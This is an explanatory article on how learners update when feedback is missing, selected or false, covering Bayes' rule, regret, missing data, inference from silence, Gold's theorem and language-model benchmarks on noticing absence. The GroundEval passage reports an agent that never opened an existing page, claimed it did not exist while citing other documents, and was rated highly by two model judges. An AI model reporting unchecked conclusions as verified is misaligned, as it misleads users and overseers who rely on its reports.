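# Learning from absence of evidence: how a learner can update when feedback is missing or deceptive

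## What does a learner need from feedback, and how can feedback fail?

A three-card monte dealer shows a player a queen, lays it face down beside two other cards and moves the cards around. The player has watched strangers bet on where the queen is, and some of them won. Those wins and losses are the player's only evidence, and some of the strangers may work for the dealer.

The player is a learner, meaning any person, animal or program that changes its beliefs or behaviour in response to data. Feedback is any later observation that bears on how good a guess or action was. Most accounts of learning assume that the learner guesses, finds out what happened, and guesses better next time. Statisticians, economists, psychologists and computer scientists have also studied what a learner can do when feedback is missing or deceptive. Their work relies on a small set of ideas about belief, loss and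 data.

### Beliefs and Bayes' rule

A learner starts with a hypothesis class, the set of accounts of the world it can consider. For a doctor checking a patient for one illness, the class may be just "sick" and "healthy". The prior is the probability the learner gives each hypothesis before seeing the data, and the posterior is the probability it gives afterwards. The change from prior to posterior depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another.

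Bayes' rule takes its simplest form in odds, meaning the probability of one hypothesis divided by the probability of its rival:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

*Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes a population with one sick person for every four healthy ones, so the prior odds of sickness are 1 : 4. A test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy, a likelihood ratio of 3 : 1. After a positive result, the odds are 3 : 4, or a probability of about 43%. Counting people gives the same answer. In a group of 100, 18 of the 20 sick people and 24 of the 80 healthy people test positive, so 18 of the 42 positives are sick. If the test's errors are independent, a second positive moves the odds to 9 : 4 (69%) and a third to 27 : 4 (87%).

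Two doctors who disagree about how common the illness is can still agree on the 3 : 1 ratio, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) attributes much of the rule's appeal to this. The ratio matters more than how well either hypothesis predicts the observation by itself. *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, stresses that a hypothesis can make an observation quite probable and still lose ground to a rival that makes the observation more probable. When the ratio is 1, the odds don't change. A test that turns positive for 90% of the sick and 90% of the healthy leaves the odds at 1 : 4 however often the doctor repeats it.

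The rule cannot reach a hypothesis outside the class. Suppose the test kit is broken and comes back positive for everyone. A doctor who assumes the kit works will conclude after three positives that a patient has an 87% chance of being sick, when the correct figure is still 20%. A more suspicious doctor might start by assigning a 1% chance to the kit being broken. With a working kit, 42% of patients from this population test positive, so twelve positive patients in a row have a probability of about 1 in 33,000. After such a run, the suspicious doctor's odds that the kit is broken are about 335 to 1. The trusting doctor concludes from the same results only that each patient is more likely than average to be sick.

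### Loss and regret

The results of a learner's choices often matter more than its beliefs. Loss measures how badly a guess or an action did in one round. Total loss is a poor measure of learning because some problems are harder than others, so researchers use regret, which is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed action in hindsight.

Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, introduces regret with a guessing game. In each round an adversary secretly picks a number between 0 and 1, the learner guesses it, and the adversary reveals it. The learner's loss is the squared difference. If the numbers were drawn at random from a fixed distribution, even a learner who knew the distribution could do no better on average than guess its mean, and the expected loss each round would be the variance. It makes sense to subtract this unavoidable loss when judging a learner. For an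 arbitrary sequence of numbers, regret instead subtracts the loss of the best single guess in hindsight, which is the average of the numbers.

Guessing the average of the numbers so far works well in this game. Orabona proves that over T rounds this strategy's regret is at most 4 + 4 ln T (ln is the natural logarithm), even if the adversary picks each number after seeing the guess. The proof imagines a second player whose average also includes the number about to appear, and who therefore does at least as well as the best fixed guess. The real learner's average is missing only that number, which shifts an average of t numbers by at most 1/t. The learner's loss in round t is therefore at most 4/t greater than the imagined player's, and these differences add up to at most 4 + 4 ln T over T rounds.

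After 1,000 rounds the bound is about 32, or 0.03 per round. After a million rounds it is about 59, or 0.00006 per round. Regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds counts as learning because the learner's average loss per round approaches that of the best fixed action. A learner whose regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, say by half a point each time, falls as far short of the best action in the millionth round as in the first.

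The guarantee applies to much more than guessing numbers. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) reviews a method called exponential weights, which is more likely to choose an action the higher its total payoff so far. With two actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, its expected regret per round is at most 0.17 after 100 rounds and 0.017 after 10,000. But this result assumes that the learner observes the payoff of every action after each round, including the one it did not take. Much of the difficulty in learning from poor feedback arises because the learner no longer observes all of these payoffs.

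Low regret does not guarantee low loss, because regret compares the learner only with the best fixed guess. If the numbers in the guessing game alternate between 0 and 1, the best fixed guess is 0.5, which has a loss of 0.25 every round, while a learner that spotted the pattern would have no loss. The learner does not need to know its own regret, because the guarantee comes from the proof. The statistician Leonard Savage, who seems to have been the first to propose the measure, in 1951, disliked the name. Orabona quotes his complaint that it was "charged with emotion" and might lead people to think that the loss always becomes known.

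### Four conditions of feedback

Someone who guesses every evening whether it will rain the next day gets full feedback. They see whether it rained no matter what they guessed, so they also know how the opposite guess would have done.

A doctor who sends a patient home with the wrong diagnosis may get no feedback. Rottman, Caddick and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, point out that the patient may never receive the right diagnosis, and that if another doctor does find it, the first doctor may not hear about it. They cite a report that physicians often learn by accident how their diagnoses turned out, for instance by receiving a malpractice subpoena or running into a colleague.

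The same doctor also faces selected feedback. A reporting rule is the process, natural or deliberate, that decides which facts reach the learner. Here the rule is that patients report if they come back, and Rottman and colleagues note that a patient may avoid a physician whose error harmed them. Even if everything returning patients say is true, it can make the doctor's record look better than it is. A learner's own decisions can also act as a reporting rule. According to *Predictive judgment, continuity baselines, and earned deference in elite sport selection*, selected athletes then receive coaching, funding and starts, while those left out often lose the conditions they would need to produce comparable evidence.

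A cook gets false feedback when guests praise a bad dish out of politeness. If the cook knows that these guests praise everything, their praise has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the cook is no worse off than with silent guests. A cook who believes the praise is worse off, and will serve the dish again with more confidence.

Many real cases fall between full feedback and none. In a foreword to Orabona's book, the computer scientist Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi describes a learner that must give each item one of ten labels. The environment might reveal the correct label, or it might reveal only whether the learner's label was correct. The second kind is called bandit feedback, and under it a wrong guess rules out one label and leaves nine. The general theory of such problems is partial monitoring, which covers repeated decisions in which the learner's feedback may differ from its loss.

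Psychologists make a coarser distinction between "kind" learning environments, where feedback is rapid, accurate, repeated and unambiguous, and "wicked" ones, where it is delayed, noisy, incomplete or misleading. The problems in wicked environments vary widely in seriousness. Delay slows learning, and a patient learner can usually average out noise, but when feedback is selected or false, more of the same data may not help at all.

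### When two worlds produce the same data

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable when any two different values of it, γ and γ′, produce different distributions of data, P_γ and P_γ′ (notation from *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification*, 2026). If the two distributions are the same, a learner can't tell γ from γ′ even with infinite data.

*Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) gives a very small game in which feedback is uninformative. The learner has two actions, the world has two possible outcomes, and a mismatch gives a loss of 1, but the learner sees the same symbol whatever happens. This is like a spam filter that cannot read the messages and is never told whether it was right. Its observations would be identical whether every message were spam or none were, so the likelihood ratio between these two possibilities is always 1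 and its posterior stays equal to its prior.

The program's regret is just as bad. Suppose its rule, which may involve coin flips, labels 300 of 1,000 messages as spam on average. It does so in both worlds because it cannot tell them apart, so it averages 700 mistakes where everything is spam and 300 where nothing is. For any rule, these two averages add up to 1,000, so the program averages at least 500 mistakes in at least one of the worlds. A fixed action would have made none there, so regret grows in proportion to the number of messages.

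Between full identification and this extreme, the data may limit a quantity to a range, which economists call its identified set. Say a doctor gives a treatment to 100 patients, 60 come back, and 54 of those are cured. The other 40 may all be cured or all still be ill, so the cure rate among the 100 is between 54% and 94%. Treating 100,000 patients who return at the same rate would give more precise estimates of both end points for patients in general, but the 40-point gap between them would remain.

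### Knowing the truth and acting well

The doctor in this example may want to know the cure rate, or may only want to choose the better treatment. The cure rate is somewhere from 54% to 94%, so if the alternative is known to cure 50% of such patients, the doctor can already choose. In the setting of *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification*, the best action depends only on whether a single payoff number is positive or negative. For the doctor, that number is the difference between the two cure rates, which is certain to be positive because it lies between 4 and 44 percentage points. If the alternative cures 70%, the difference could be anywhere from −16 to +24 points, and more data of the same kind cannot settle the choice.

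A learner can sometimes compare actions without knowing the absolute value of any of them. A commuter choosing between two roads that end in the same toll tunnel does not need to know the toll. Lattimore and Szepesvári point out that a learner can find the best action by estimating only the differences between the actions' losses. They also note that in some games a learner can keep its regret low even though it cannot estimate the losses themselves.

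The two aims can also conflict. A diner who always returns to the restaurant that seems best will eat well but learn little about the others. *Pure Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2008) proves this trade-off for a learner that tries out options and then recommends one. The tighter the limit on its regret during the trial period, the larger the minimum error of its recommendation. For long trials, trying all options equally often is a good benchmark. In short or moderate trials, the conflict is milder, and some strategies designed for low regret gave better recommendations than this benchmark.

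How much a learner needs to know depends on its task. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) studied agents that pursue goals in an environment where each action leads to various next states with fixed probabilities. They proved that an agent can be optimal for goals that depend only on its next step while its behaviour reveals nothing about those probabilities. Such an agent only has to rank its actions. It prefers an action that works 90% of the time to one that works 80%, and would make the same choice if the figures were 9% and 8%.

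Suppose instead that the agent must choose between two goals with many steps, either making a certain transition happen at most k times in n attempts or making it happen more than k times. A competent agent chooses whichever is more probable. By raising k and noting where the agent switches, an observer can estimate roughly how often the transition happens, so the agent's behaviour must already contain that information. For a transition with probability one half, and an agent that achieves every goal at least 90% as often as the best possible agent, the theorem limits the error of this estimate to at most 0.11 for goals of up to 50 steps and 0.011 for goals of up to 5,000. In experiments in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues found that the average error shrank as the agent learned to handle longer goals, even though it still failed completely at some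 of them.

They add that an agent does not necessarily plan with the world model encoded in its choices. Their proof assumed an agent that never randomises and sees the whole state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed both assumptions. An agent that picks its actions partly at random must still have learned how its environment behaves, provided it achieves its goals more than half as often as the best possible agent. However, an observer can extract only a less precise estimate from such an agent.

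## When does silence count as evidence?

A woman who has lost her keys thinks there is a 50% chance that they are in her car. If they are, a search has an 80% chance of finding them. She searches the car and finds nothing.

Bayes' rule handles this like any other observation. Let H be the hypothesis that the keys are in the car and E the event that she finds them. She either finds them or she doesn't, so the probability of not finding them is 1 − P(E | H) if H is true and 1 − P(E | not H) if it is false. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio of silence:

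(1 − P(E | H)) / (1 − P(E | not H))

For the car, this is (1 − 0.8) / (1 − 0), or 1/5. Her odds go from 1 : 1 to 1 : 5, a probability of 1/6. If two more searches fail, and each had its own 80% chance of success, the odds fall to 1 : 125 and the probability to 0.8%.

The last step assumes that the searches are independent. Suppose she misses the keys one time in five because a fifth of the places they could be in the car are under the seats, where she never looks. A first empty search still lowers the probability that the keys are in the car to 1/6, but repeating the search doesn't lower it further, because if they are in the car, they must be under a seat.

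Successive observations can also become more informative. Stanley (2026), in *Evidence of absence*, imagines a box of 100 bags with 100 balls in each. Every ball is white except for one black ball in one of the bags. An assistant picks a bag at random and takes out 99 balls, all of them white. An all-white bag always gives this result, while the bag with the black ball gives it one time in 100, so the probability that the assistant picked the bag with the black ball falls from 1% to about 0.01%. The first white ball has a likelihood ratio of 99/100 and barely changes the probability. The ninety-ninth has a ratio of 1/2, because if the black ball were in the bag, it would be one of the last two. A white hundredth ball would have a ratio of 0 and rule out the bag with the black ball.

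### When silence means nothing, or the opposite

The saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is correct when the likelihood ratio is 1, meaning that the evidence is equally likely to be missing whether or not the thing exists. For example, a person looking at the night sky with the naked eye would see no planets around other stars whether or not there were any.

The saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is nearly correct when the evidence E is improbable even if the hypothesis H is true. The essay on Read the Sequences gives the example of gaps in the fossil record. Fossils rarely form, so a missing one is only weak evidence that a species never existed. If an extinct species had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaving a fossil that someone has since found, the lack of one has a likelihood ratio of 0.999, although a single find would prove that the species existed.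 The saying is also correct if "evidence of absence" means proof, because finding nothing proves absence only when the search could not have missed, which makes the ratio 0.

Silence can even favour H if H makes E less likely. Yates's *The silence that speaks* recounts how, during the Second World War, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing in Western journals and inferred that the Allies were hiding work on a bomb.

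Earl Warren, later governor of California, made a similar argument at a congressional hearing in February 1942. When someone pointed out that Japanese-Americans had committed no sabotage, Warren replied that this was the most ominous sign of all, because it suggested that saboteurs were waiting for a coordinated attack. The essay argues that a secret organisation might well hold back, but that an absence of sabotage is even more likely if no such organisation exists. The ratio is therefore below 1, and the lack of sabotage should have made Warren less suspicious.

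### Why expected updates cancel

Warren's position would have had a further cost. If the lack of sabotage raised the probability of a secret organisation, then an act of sabotage would have had to lower it. This follows from the fact that H is true either together with E or without it:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

The prior is a weighted average of the two possible posteriors, so it lies between them. If one is higher than the prior, the other must be lower. Since P(E) and P(not E) add up to 1, subtracting P(H) from both sides gives

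P(E) × [P(H | E) − P(H)] + P(not E) × [P(H | not E) − P(H)] = 0

The two brackets are the changes in belief after seeing E and after not seeing it. They cancel out when each is weighted by how probable the learner thinks that outcome is. This result is called conservation of expected evidence.

Before the first search of the car, the woman has a 40% chance of finding the keys, which would raise her probability by 50 points, and a 60% chance of finding nothing, which would lower it by 33⅓ points. Multiplying each chance by its change gives 20 points in both cases, so the expected rise and fall cancel out. The rule also determines how much a surprising result should change a belief. A scientist who is 95% sure that an experiment will support a theory, and who would then raise their confidence by one point, has to lower it by 19 points if the experiment doesn't support the theory.

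Searching is still useful. If the keys are in the car, searching raises the woman's probability that they are there by 33⅓ points on average, and if they are not, it lowers that probability by the same amount. These changes cancel only because she doesn't yet know which case she is in.

### Gaps in a data set

The woman knows how good her search is, but a doctor looking at a table of results with some empty cells often doesn't know why they are empty, and the right conclusion depends on the reason. Statisticians classify these reasons using a scheme that goes back to a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin.

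Data are missing completely at random if the chance of a gap has nothing to do with any of the values, as when a laboratory accidentally drops some samples. They are missing at random if the chance depends only on values the learner can see. They are missing not at random if the chance depends on the missing values themselves, even after the learner accounts for everything it can see. The middle term is confusing because the gaps in data that are "missing at random" can follow a strong pattern.

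Suppose a doctor treats 100 younger patients, of whom 90 recover, and 100 older ones, of whom 50 recover. The true recovery rate is 70%, but the doctor learns only the results of patients who come back.

| Kind of gap | Who comes back | Cured among those who come back | Average of the two age groups' rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completely at random | Half of every group | 70 of 100 (70%) | 70% |
| At random | 80% of younger patients, 20% of older ones | 82 of 100 (82%) | 70% |
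| Not at random | 60% of the cured, 20% of those still ill | 84 of 96 (88%) | 86% |

In the first row the doctor can ignore the gaps. In the second, ignoring them gives 82%, because younger patients recover more often and make up most of those who return. The doctor can correct this by working out the rate for each age group and averaging the two, since the groups are the same size. In the third row the correction hardly helps, because within each age group the cured are still more likely to come back.

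A doctor who knew the return rates in the third row could work out how many patients were cured and how many stayed ill. Dividing the 84 cured patients who returned by 0.6 gives 140, and dividing the 12 ill ones by 0.2 gives 60. But the doctor can't learn these rates from the data. Among the patients who returned, 54 of 56 younger ones and 30 of 40 older ones were cured. The doctor would see the same numbers if the treatment cured 96% of the young and 75% of the old and patients came back regardless of the result. The cure rate is therefore not identifiable without some knowledge of the reporting rule. The doctor could get that knowledge by phoning a random sample of the patients who stayed away, provided they answered.

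### Symptoms nobody mentioned

A learner can treat silence as evidence when it knows enough about what would have been reported. When a doctor asks "What is bothering you today?" and the patient mentions only a rash, the doctor can infer that the patient probably doesn't have crushing chest pain. Peot and Shachter (2013), in *Learning From What You Don't Observe*, built this inference into diagnostic software. Earlier programs treated unmentioned symptoms as unknown, so they asked about diseases that the patient's first answer had already made unlikely.

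Their model needs two numbers for each symptom. The reportability, P, is the chance that a patient who has the symptom will bring it up in answer to an open question. The reporting bias, B, is how many times more likely a patient with the symptom is to report on it than a patient without it, who might volunteer that they have no rash. A patient without the symptom therefore mentions it with probability P/B, and the likelihood ratio of silence is

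(1 − P) / (1 − P/B)

In Peot and Shachter's example, the reportability of a rash is 0.95 and the bias is 5, meaning that patients with a rash are five times as likely to mention it as patients without one are to mention clear skin. A patient with a rash therefore stays silent 5% of the time and a patient without one 81% of the time, so silence is about 16 times as likely from a patient without a rash. With a bias of 1, patients would be just as ready to mention clear skin as a rash, so silence would be equally likely in both cases for any reportability below 1.

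Peot and Shachter tried the model on a program that a hand surgeon had designed for a clinic specialising in trapped nerves. More than three-quarters of the clinic's patients had carpal tunnel syndrome, which affects the wrist. They entered three symptoms of a different disorder, cubital tunnel syndrome, in which the nerve is trapped at the elbow. When the program ignored silence, it rated carpal tunnel syndrome nearly as probable as the elbow disorder because carpal tunnel syndrome was so common. With reportability at 0.9 and an increasing bias, the probabilities of the competing disorders fell by more than a factor of ten. Disorders with many obvious symptoms tended to fall the most, since the patient had mentioned none of those symptoms.

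Patients differ in how much they volunteer, and the software can estimate this from the number of symptoms a patient brings up. Silence about a symptom is stronger evidence of its absence when the patient is talkative or the symptom is severe. In one version of the model, a patient who mentions a minor symptom with probability p mentions a major one with probability 2p − p², so a patient with a 60% chance of mentioning a rash has an 84% chance of mentioning chest pain. Peot and Shachter start with a 1% chance of a heart attack, which in their example always causes chest pain. If the patient mentions only a rash, the chance of a heart attack falls to 0.18%. If the patient mentions only chest pain, the chance of a rash falls less, from 1% to 0.4%, because someone with chest pain might not bother to mention a rash.

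The model assumes that patients neither lie nor withhold information for strategic reasons. Its inference from silence about a symptom lasts only until the doctor asks about that symptom directly, when the answer replaces it. Peot and Shachter accept that the final diagnosis may change little, and that the main benefit may be a better order of questions.

### How people judge missing evidence

To learn from silence, a person has to know something about their own ability to observe. In *Inference about Absence as a Window into the Mental Self-Model*, Mazor argues that representing something as absent requires knowing that one would have known if it were present. Someone with a blocked nose learns very little from not smelling gas. Expectations about the world matter too. Ben Shoshan, Lanir and Goldstein (2026) point out that we notice when a friend hasn't arrived because we were expecting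 them.

People seem to be reasonably good at weighing an absence once they are thinking about it. An event that hasn't happened yet may just be late, or it may never happen. If it should occur on one day in ten, the chance of 20 days without it is 12%, which is reason to suspect that it never will. If it should occur on one day in 100, the chance is 82%. *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (Hsu, Horng, Griffiths and Chater, 2017) reports two experiments that varied how much people should expect an absence. Participants distinguished coincidences from real patterns in a way consistent with a simple Bayesian model.

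*Learning absence exceptions to general rules* (Hsu and Chater, 2009) uses the example of a group of men who wear blue or brown ties to a weekly dinner, except for one man who never wears blue. This exception should be easy to spot if the others usually wear blue and hard if they rarely do. People's learning followed the same pattern in a computer-based experiment. A child faces a similar problem in working out which sentences a language doesn't allow.

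People also take account of why data are missing. Hayes, Banner and colleagues (2019), in *Selective sampling and inductive inference*, asked 100 students to imagine they were scientists on an unexplored island. Everyone saw 20 small birds with "plaxium blood". Some students heard that there had been time to sample only small birds. Others heard that the sample included only animals that had tested positive for plaxium blood. In the first case, the sampling rule explains why there were no other animals. In the second, any animal with the blood could have turned up, so the lack of mice and ostriches suggests they don't have it. If plaxium blood were equally common in small birds and four other kinds of animal, each sampled animal would have had only a one-in-five chance of being a small bird.

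Across four experiments, people who believed that the blood test had determined which animals were in the sample were less willing to assume that other animals had the property. Everyone saw the same birds, so the difference came from their beliefs about the missing animals.

Enke (2017), in *What You See Is All There Is*, found that people did much worse on a task that required arithmetic. A computer drew 15 numbers from the set 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and the subject had to estimate their average. The subject received one of these numbers, and five computer players each received another. Players with numbers above 100 joined a red group, and the rest joined a blue group. The subject then saw the numbers of everyone in their own group, plus a few from the other group if their own was small. A subject in the red group could infer that any player they didn't see had a number below 100,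 or 70 on average. These data are missing not at random, but the subject knows the exact reporting rule.

In one round the subject's own number was 130 and the visible players had 130, 150 and 110. These four numbers average 130. Counting the two missing players as 70 each lowers the estimate to 110, and the true answer was 106. Control subjects, who saw 70 in place of each missing number, gave a median estimate of 110. Subjects who had to work out the missing numbers themselves gave a median of 128.

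About 40% of the 48 subjects in the harder condition corrected almost fully for the missing players. Most of the others ignored the missing players completely, and very often gave exactly the average of what they could see. The problem seems to have been inattention, because neglect became much less common when Enke pointed subjects towards the missing players without telling them how to adjust. Showing subjects other people's conflicting estimates had almost no effect. Lack of skill doesn't explain the neglect well, because subjects had to pass a quiz on the rules before starting, and most could work out a missing player's average number when Enke asked for it directly.

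This may explain why the experiments with birds gave a more encouraging result. Hayes and colleagues' cover story drew attention to the sampling rule, and their participants had no sums to distract them from it.

### How language models judge missing evidence

Language models have had trouble even noticing gaps. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 4,302 tasks using poems, number sequences and proposed changes to code. The models received each original along with a copy missing about a tenth of its lines or numbers, and had to identify what was missing. Their F1 score penalises both missed omissions and false alarms, and a perfect score is 100%.

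The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 71.2%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came second with 69.6%. No model scored above 40% on the computer code. A simple program that compared the two versions line by line could have solved every task. When Fu and colleagues inserted extra lines instead of removing them, the three models they tested scored about 99.5% on the poems and at least 86% on the code.

Their explanation is that these models work by directing attention to pieces of text, and a deleted line leaves nothing to attend to. To check this, they put a "missing line" marker wherever they had deleted something. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 66.9% to 83.3% (both without extended reasoning), and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2% to 62.1%. That fits the explanation, though the markers also made the task easier by showing where every gap was. The models are from the first half of 2025 and several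 generations old, so their scores are better evidence of a difference between insertions and omissions than of what current models can do.

A model that detects a gap must still interpret it. In August 2026, Min, Edemacu and colleagues tested this in *When Absence Is Evidence*. In one example, the model must say whether any paper at a conference had "calibrated retrieval" in its title, given a list of titles that don't contain the phrase. If the list is the official index for the whole conference, the correct answer is no. If it is the top 20 results of a keyword search, or a complete index of the main track only, the correct answer is "unknown".

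Min and colleagues generated 2,500 pairs of such questions. The two members of a pair had the same question and listed facts, and differed only in what the source covered. A model that always answered "no" would get exactly one member of every pair right. The table gives results for three models, first with a plain question and then with an explicit rule and an instruction to reason step by step. All three models are well behind the leading ones of late 2026.

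| Model | Instructions | Answered "no" when the answer was unknown | Answered "unknown" when the answer was no | Both members of a pair right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Plain | 37% | 22% | 43% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Rule and reasoning | 28% | 4% | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Plain | 41% | 12% | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Rule and reasoning | 12% | 8% | 80% |
| Gemma-4-12B | Plain | 76% | 1% | 23% |
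| Gemma-4-12B | Rule and reasoning | 25% | 5% | 71% |

The averages don't show how poorly the models handled partial lists when only the type of source implied whether a list was complete. With the rule and reasoning, they were right at least 92% of the time when such a list was complete, but only 7% to 22% of the time when it was partial. Telling models to answer "unknown" when in doubt reduced unjustified "no" answers but increased unjustified "unknown" answers. For Qwen, adding this instruction to the rule cut the first error from 27% to 13% and raised the second from 13% to 31%.

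The same weakness appeared with real conference proceedings. With the rule and reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly answered "unknown" 98% of the time when the source was a complete list for only one of the two collections in question, but 28% of the time when it was an incomplete list drawn from both. For Gemma the figures were 94% and 3%.

Requiring an answer of "no" or "unknown" leaves out the strength of the evidence, which a likelihood ratio would capture. If a keyword search for "calibrated retrieval" returns 20 other titles, such a paper is much less likely to exist, but the search doesn't rule it out. "Probably not" would be a better answer than either "no" or "unknown". The models' mistake was to treat a likelihood ratio between 0 and 1 as if it were 0.

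In these tests the researchers chose what the model saw, but an agent that can search for itself also has to look in the right places before reporting that something doesn't exist. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) tests this with a simulated company's records, which cover 60 days of messages, tickets, documents and meetings. In the 39 "Silence" questions, the agent has to determine whether an expected event took place, such as someone writing a report after an incident. Flynt scored both the answer and whether the agent had checked the relevant records, and gave the second score more than twice the weight of the first.

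DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the only model in the study, averaged 0.36 out of 1 on its answers when it could search the records and 0.49 when it couldn't. Over 39 questions, that gap equals about five correct answers, so it could be due to chance, but access to the records didn't improve the model's answers as it should have. The model scored 0.42 for checking the right records.

In one case the agent was asked whether a particular page had been created on 2 March 2026. The page existed, but the agent never opened it and reported that there was no such page, citing other documents in support. Flynt showed this answer, without the search log, to two other language models, which rated it 0.9 and 0.85 out of 1. One praised the agent for having checked all the activity on that date.

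## Can a rule be learned from correct examples alone?

A child learning English hears many valid sentences, but people rarely tell her which sentences are invalid. Suppose she believes that "Kicked Mary the boy" is good English. Her version of English contains every sentence adults say plus some extra ones, so nothing she hears will contradict it. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, calls this the logical problem of language acquisition. Children don't end up speaking such oversized languages, and it is not obvious why.

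### Gold's theorem

In 1967 E. Mark Gold formalized the problem mathematically. He defined a language as any set of strings, where a string can be a sentence, a number or anything else a learner might observe. The learner knows its hypothesis class, which is the set of possible languages, but not which one is the target. It receives an endless sequence of strings from the target, called a text. The strings can come in any order and can repeat, but every string in the target must appear. After each string, the learner guesses a language and isn't told whether the guess is right.

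The learner identifies the target in the limit if, from some point on, its guess is always the target. It can take any finite amount of time and needn't know that it has finished. To identify a class, a single learner must succeed on every text for every language in the class.

If every language in the class is finite, the learner can succeed simply by guessing that the target consists of exactly the strings it has seen so far. If the target is {3, 8, 20}, all three numbers eventually appear, and the guess is right from then on.

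The task becomes impossible if we add one infinite language, the set of all positive whole numbers, to the class of all finite sets of positive whole numbers. An adversary repeats the number 1 until the learner guesses {1}, which the learner must eventually do because 1, 1, 1, … is a text for {1}. The adversary then repeats 2 until the learner guesses {1, 2}, then 3 until it guesses {1, 2, 3}, and so on.

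If the learner ever fails to make the next guess, the adversary repeats the same number forever, and the learner fails on a finite language. If it makes every guess, the text contains every positive whole number, so the target is the infinite language, but the learner keeps returning to finite ones and never settles. Every learner therefore fails on at least one text.

The proof assumes nothing about how the learner chooses its guesses, so it covers learners with any bias, strategy or memory. The difficulty comes from some languages in the class containing others. Johnson stresses that the complexity of the individual languages doesn't matter. A class with only one language is trivial to learn, however complicated the language, because the learner can always guess it. An infinite class in which no two languages share a string is also easy, because the first string identifies the language.

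Labels remove this difficulty. Suppose every possible string eventually appears, marked as valid or invalid. The learner can go through a numbered list of the languages and guess the first one that agrees with all the labels so far. Each wrong language ahead of the target disagrees with some label, so the learner eventually rules it out. With unlimited computing power, this method works for any countable class, meaning one whose languages can be put in a numbered list.

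### Angluin's condition

In 1980 Dana Angluin showed that a learner can identify a countable class of languages from valid strings alone if and only if every language L in the class has a "tell-tale". This is a finite set of strings from L such that no language in the class that is a proper subset of L contains all of them.

One class of languages consists of the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. The number 6 is a tell-tale for the multiples of 6, because the other languages that contain 6 (the multiples of 1, 2 and 3) are all larger. A learner can identify any language in the class by guessing the multiples of the greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far. In Gold's class, the infinite language has no tell-tale, because any finite set of whole numbers is itself a smaller language in the class.

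The learner guesses the first language on its list that contains every string seen so far and whose tell-tale has appeared in full. It rules out a language that lacks part of the target once one of the missing strings appears. It never guesses a language that contains the whole target and more, because that language's tell-tale includes a string outside the target, which never appears.

If some language has no tell-tale, an adversary can use Gold's trick. The adversary presents strings from that language until the learner guesses it, then switches to a smaller language that contains all the strings so far. Once the learner guesses the smaller one, the adversary goes back to the larger one, repeating the cycle forever.

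### What the theorem implies about children

Johnson argues that Gold's theorem has little bearing on whether children are born with knowledge that narrows down the possible languages, though some writers have taken it as evidence that they are. Gold's learner must succeed on every text, including texts designed to mislead it, but has unlimited time. Children only have to cope with normal conversation, and they learn their language in a few years, after about 4.3 million sentences by one estimate. They also don't have to learn exactly the same language as their parents, only a very similar one.

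If Gold's definition set a deadline, even a class of two languages that share a string would be unlearnable, because the text could repeat that string until the deadline passed. Johnson compares Gold's theorem to Gödel's proof that no accurate calculator can compute every truth of arithmetic, a limit that has never caused problems for anyone using a calculator.

### What probability adds

Most speakers don't choose their sentences to mislead a learner. Suppose someone has a rule in mind for whole numbers from 1 to 100 and gives 8, 22, 46, 64 and 90 as examples. "Even numbers up to 100" and "all numbers up to 100" both fit. If the examples are random draws from the numbers that satisfy the rule, each has a probability of 1/50 under the first hypothesis and 1/100 under the second. In general, n examples have a likelihood of

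(1/size)ⁿ

where "size" is how many numbers satisfy the rule. The five examples therefore favour the even numbers by 2⁵, or 32 to 1. This preference for the smallest hypothesis that fits is called the size principle. It can also be calculated as the likelihood ratio of silence, because under "all numbers" the chance of seeing no odd number in five draws is 1/32. Linguists call this kind of evidence indirect negative evidence.

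Now suppose the numbers came from a hat containing tickets numbered 1 to 100, and someone who knew the rule confirmed that each one satisfied it. These five tickets were equally likely to be drawn under either hypothesis, and both hypotheses predict the same confirmations, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the lack of odd numbers is just luck. But if that person had drawn tickets privately and shown only those that satisfied the rule, the ratio would be 32 to 1 again, because any odd tickets drawn would also have been shown if the rule were "all numbers".

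So what a learner can infer from the examples depends on the reporting rule, as it did for the birds with plaxium blood. Random sampling alone isn't enough to avoid the limit in Gold's theorem. The learner also needs some idea of how often the missing strings would appear if they were valid, or it can't tell a forbidden string from a rare one.

### What does "one" mean?

The argument over indirect negative evidence has often focused on the English word "one". In "You take this red ball and I'll take that one", most people understand "one" as "red ball". A child who thought it meant just "ball" would rarely discover the mistake, because every red ball is also a ball.

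Lidz, Waxman and Freedman (2003), in *What infants know about syntax but couldn’t have learned*, looked for sentences that could correct this mistake, such as "Chris has a red ball but Max doesn't have one", said when Max has a blue ball. They searched recordings of adults talking to two children and found 792 cases in which "one" referred back to something already mentioned. Only two of these could have corrected the mistake.

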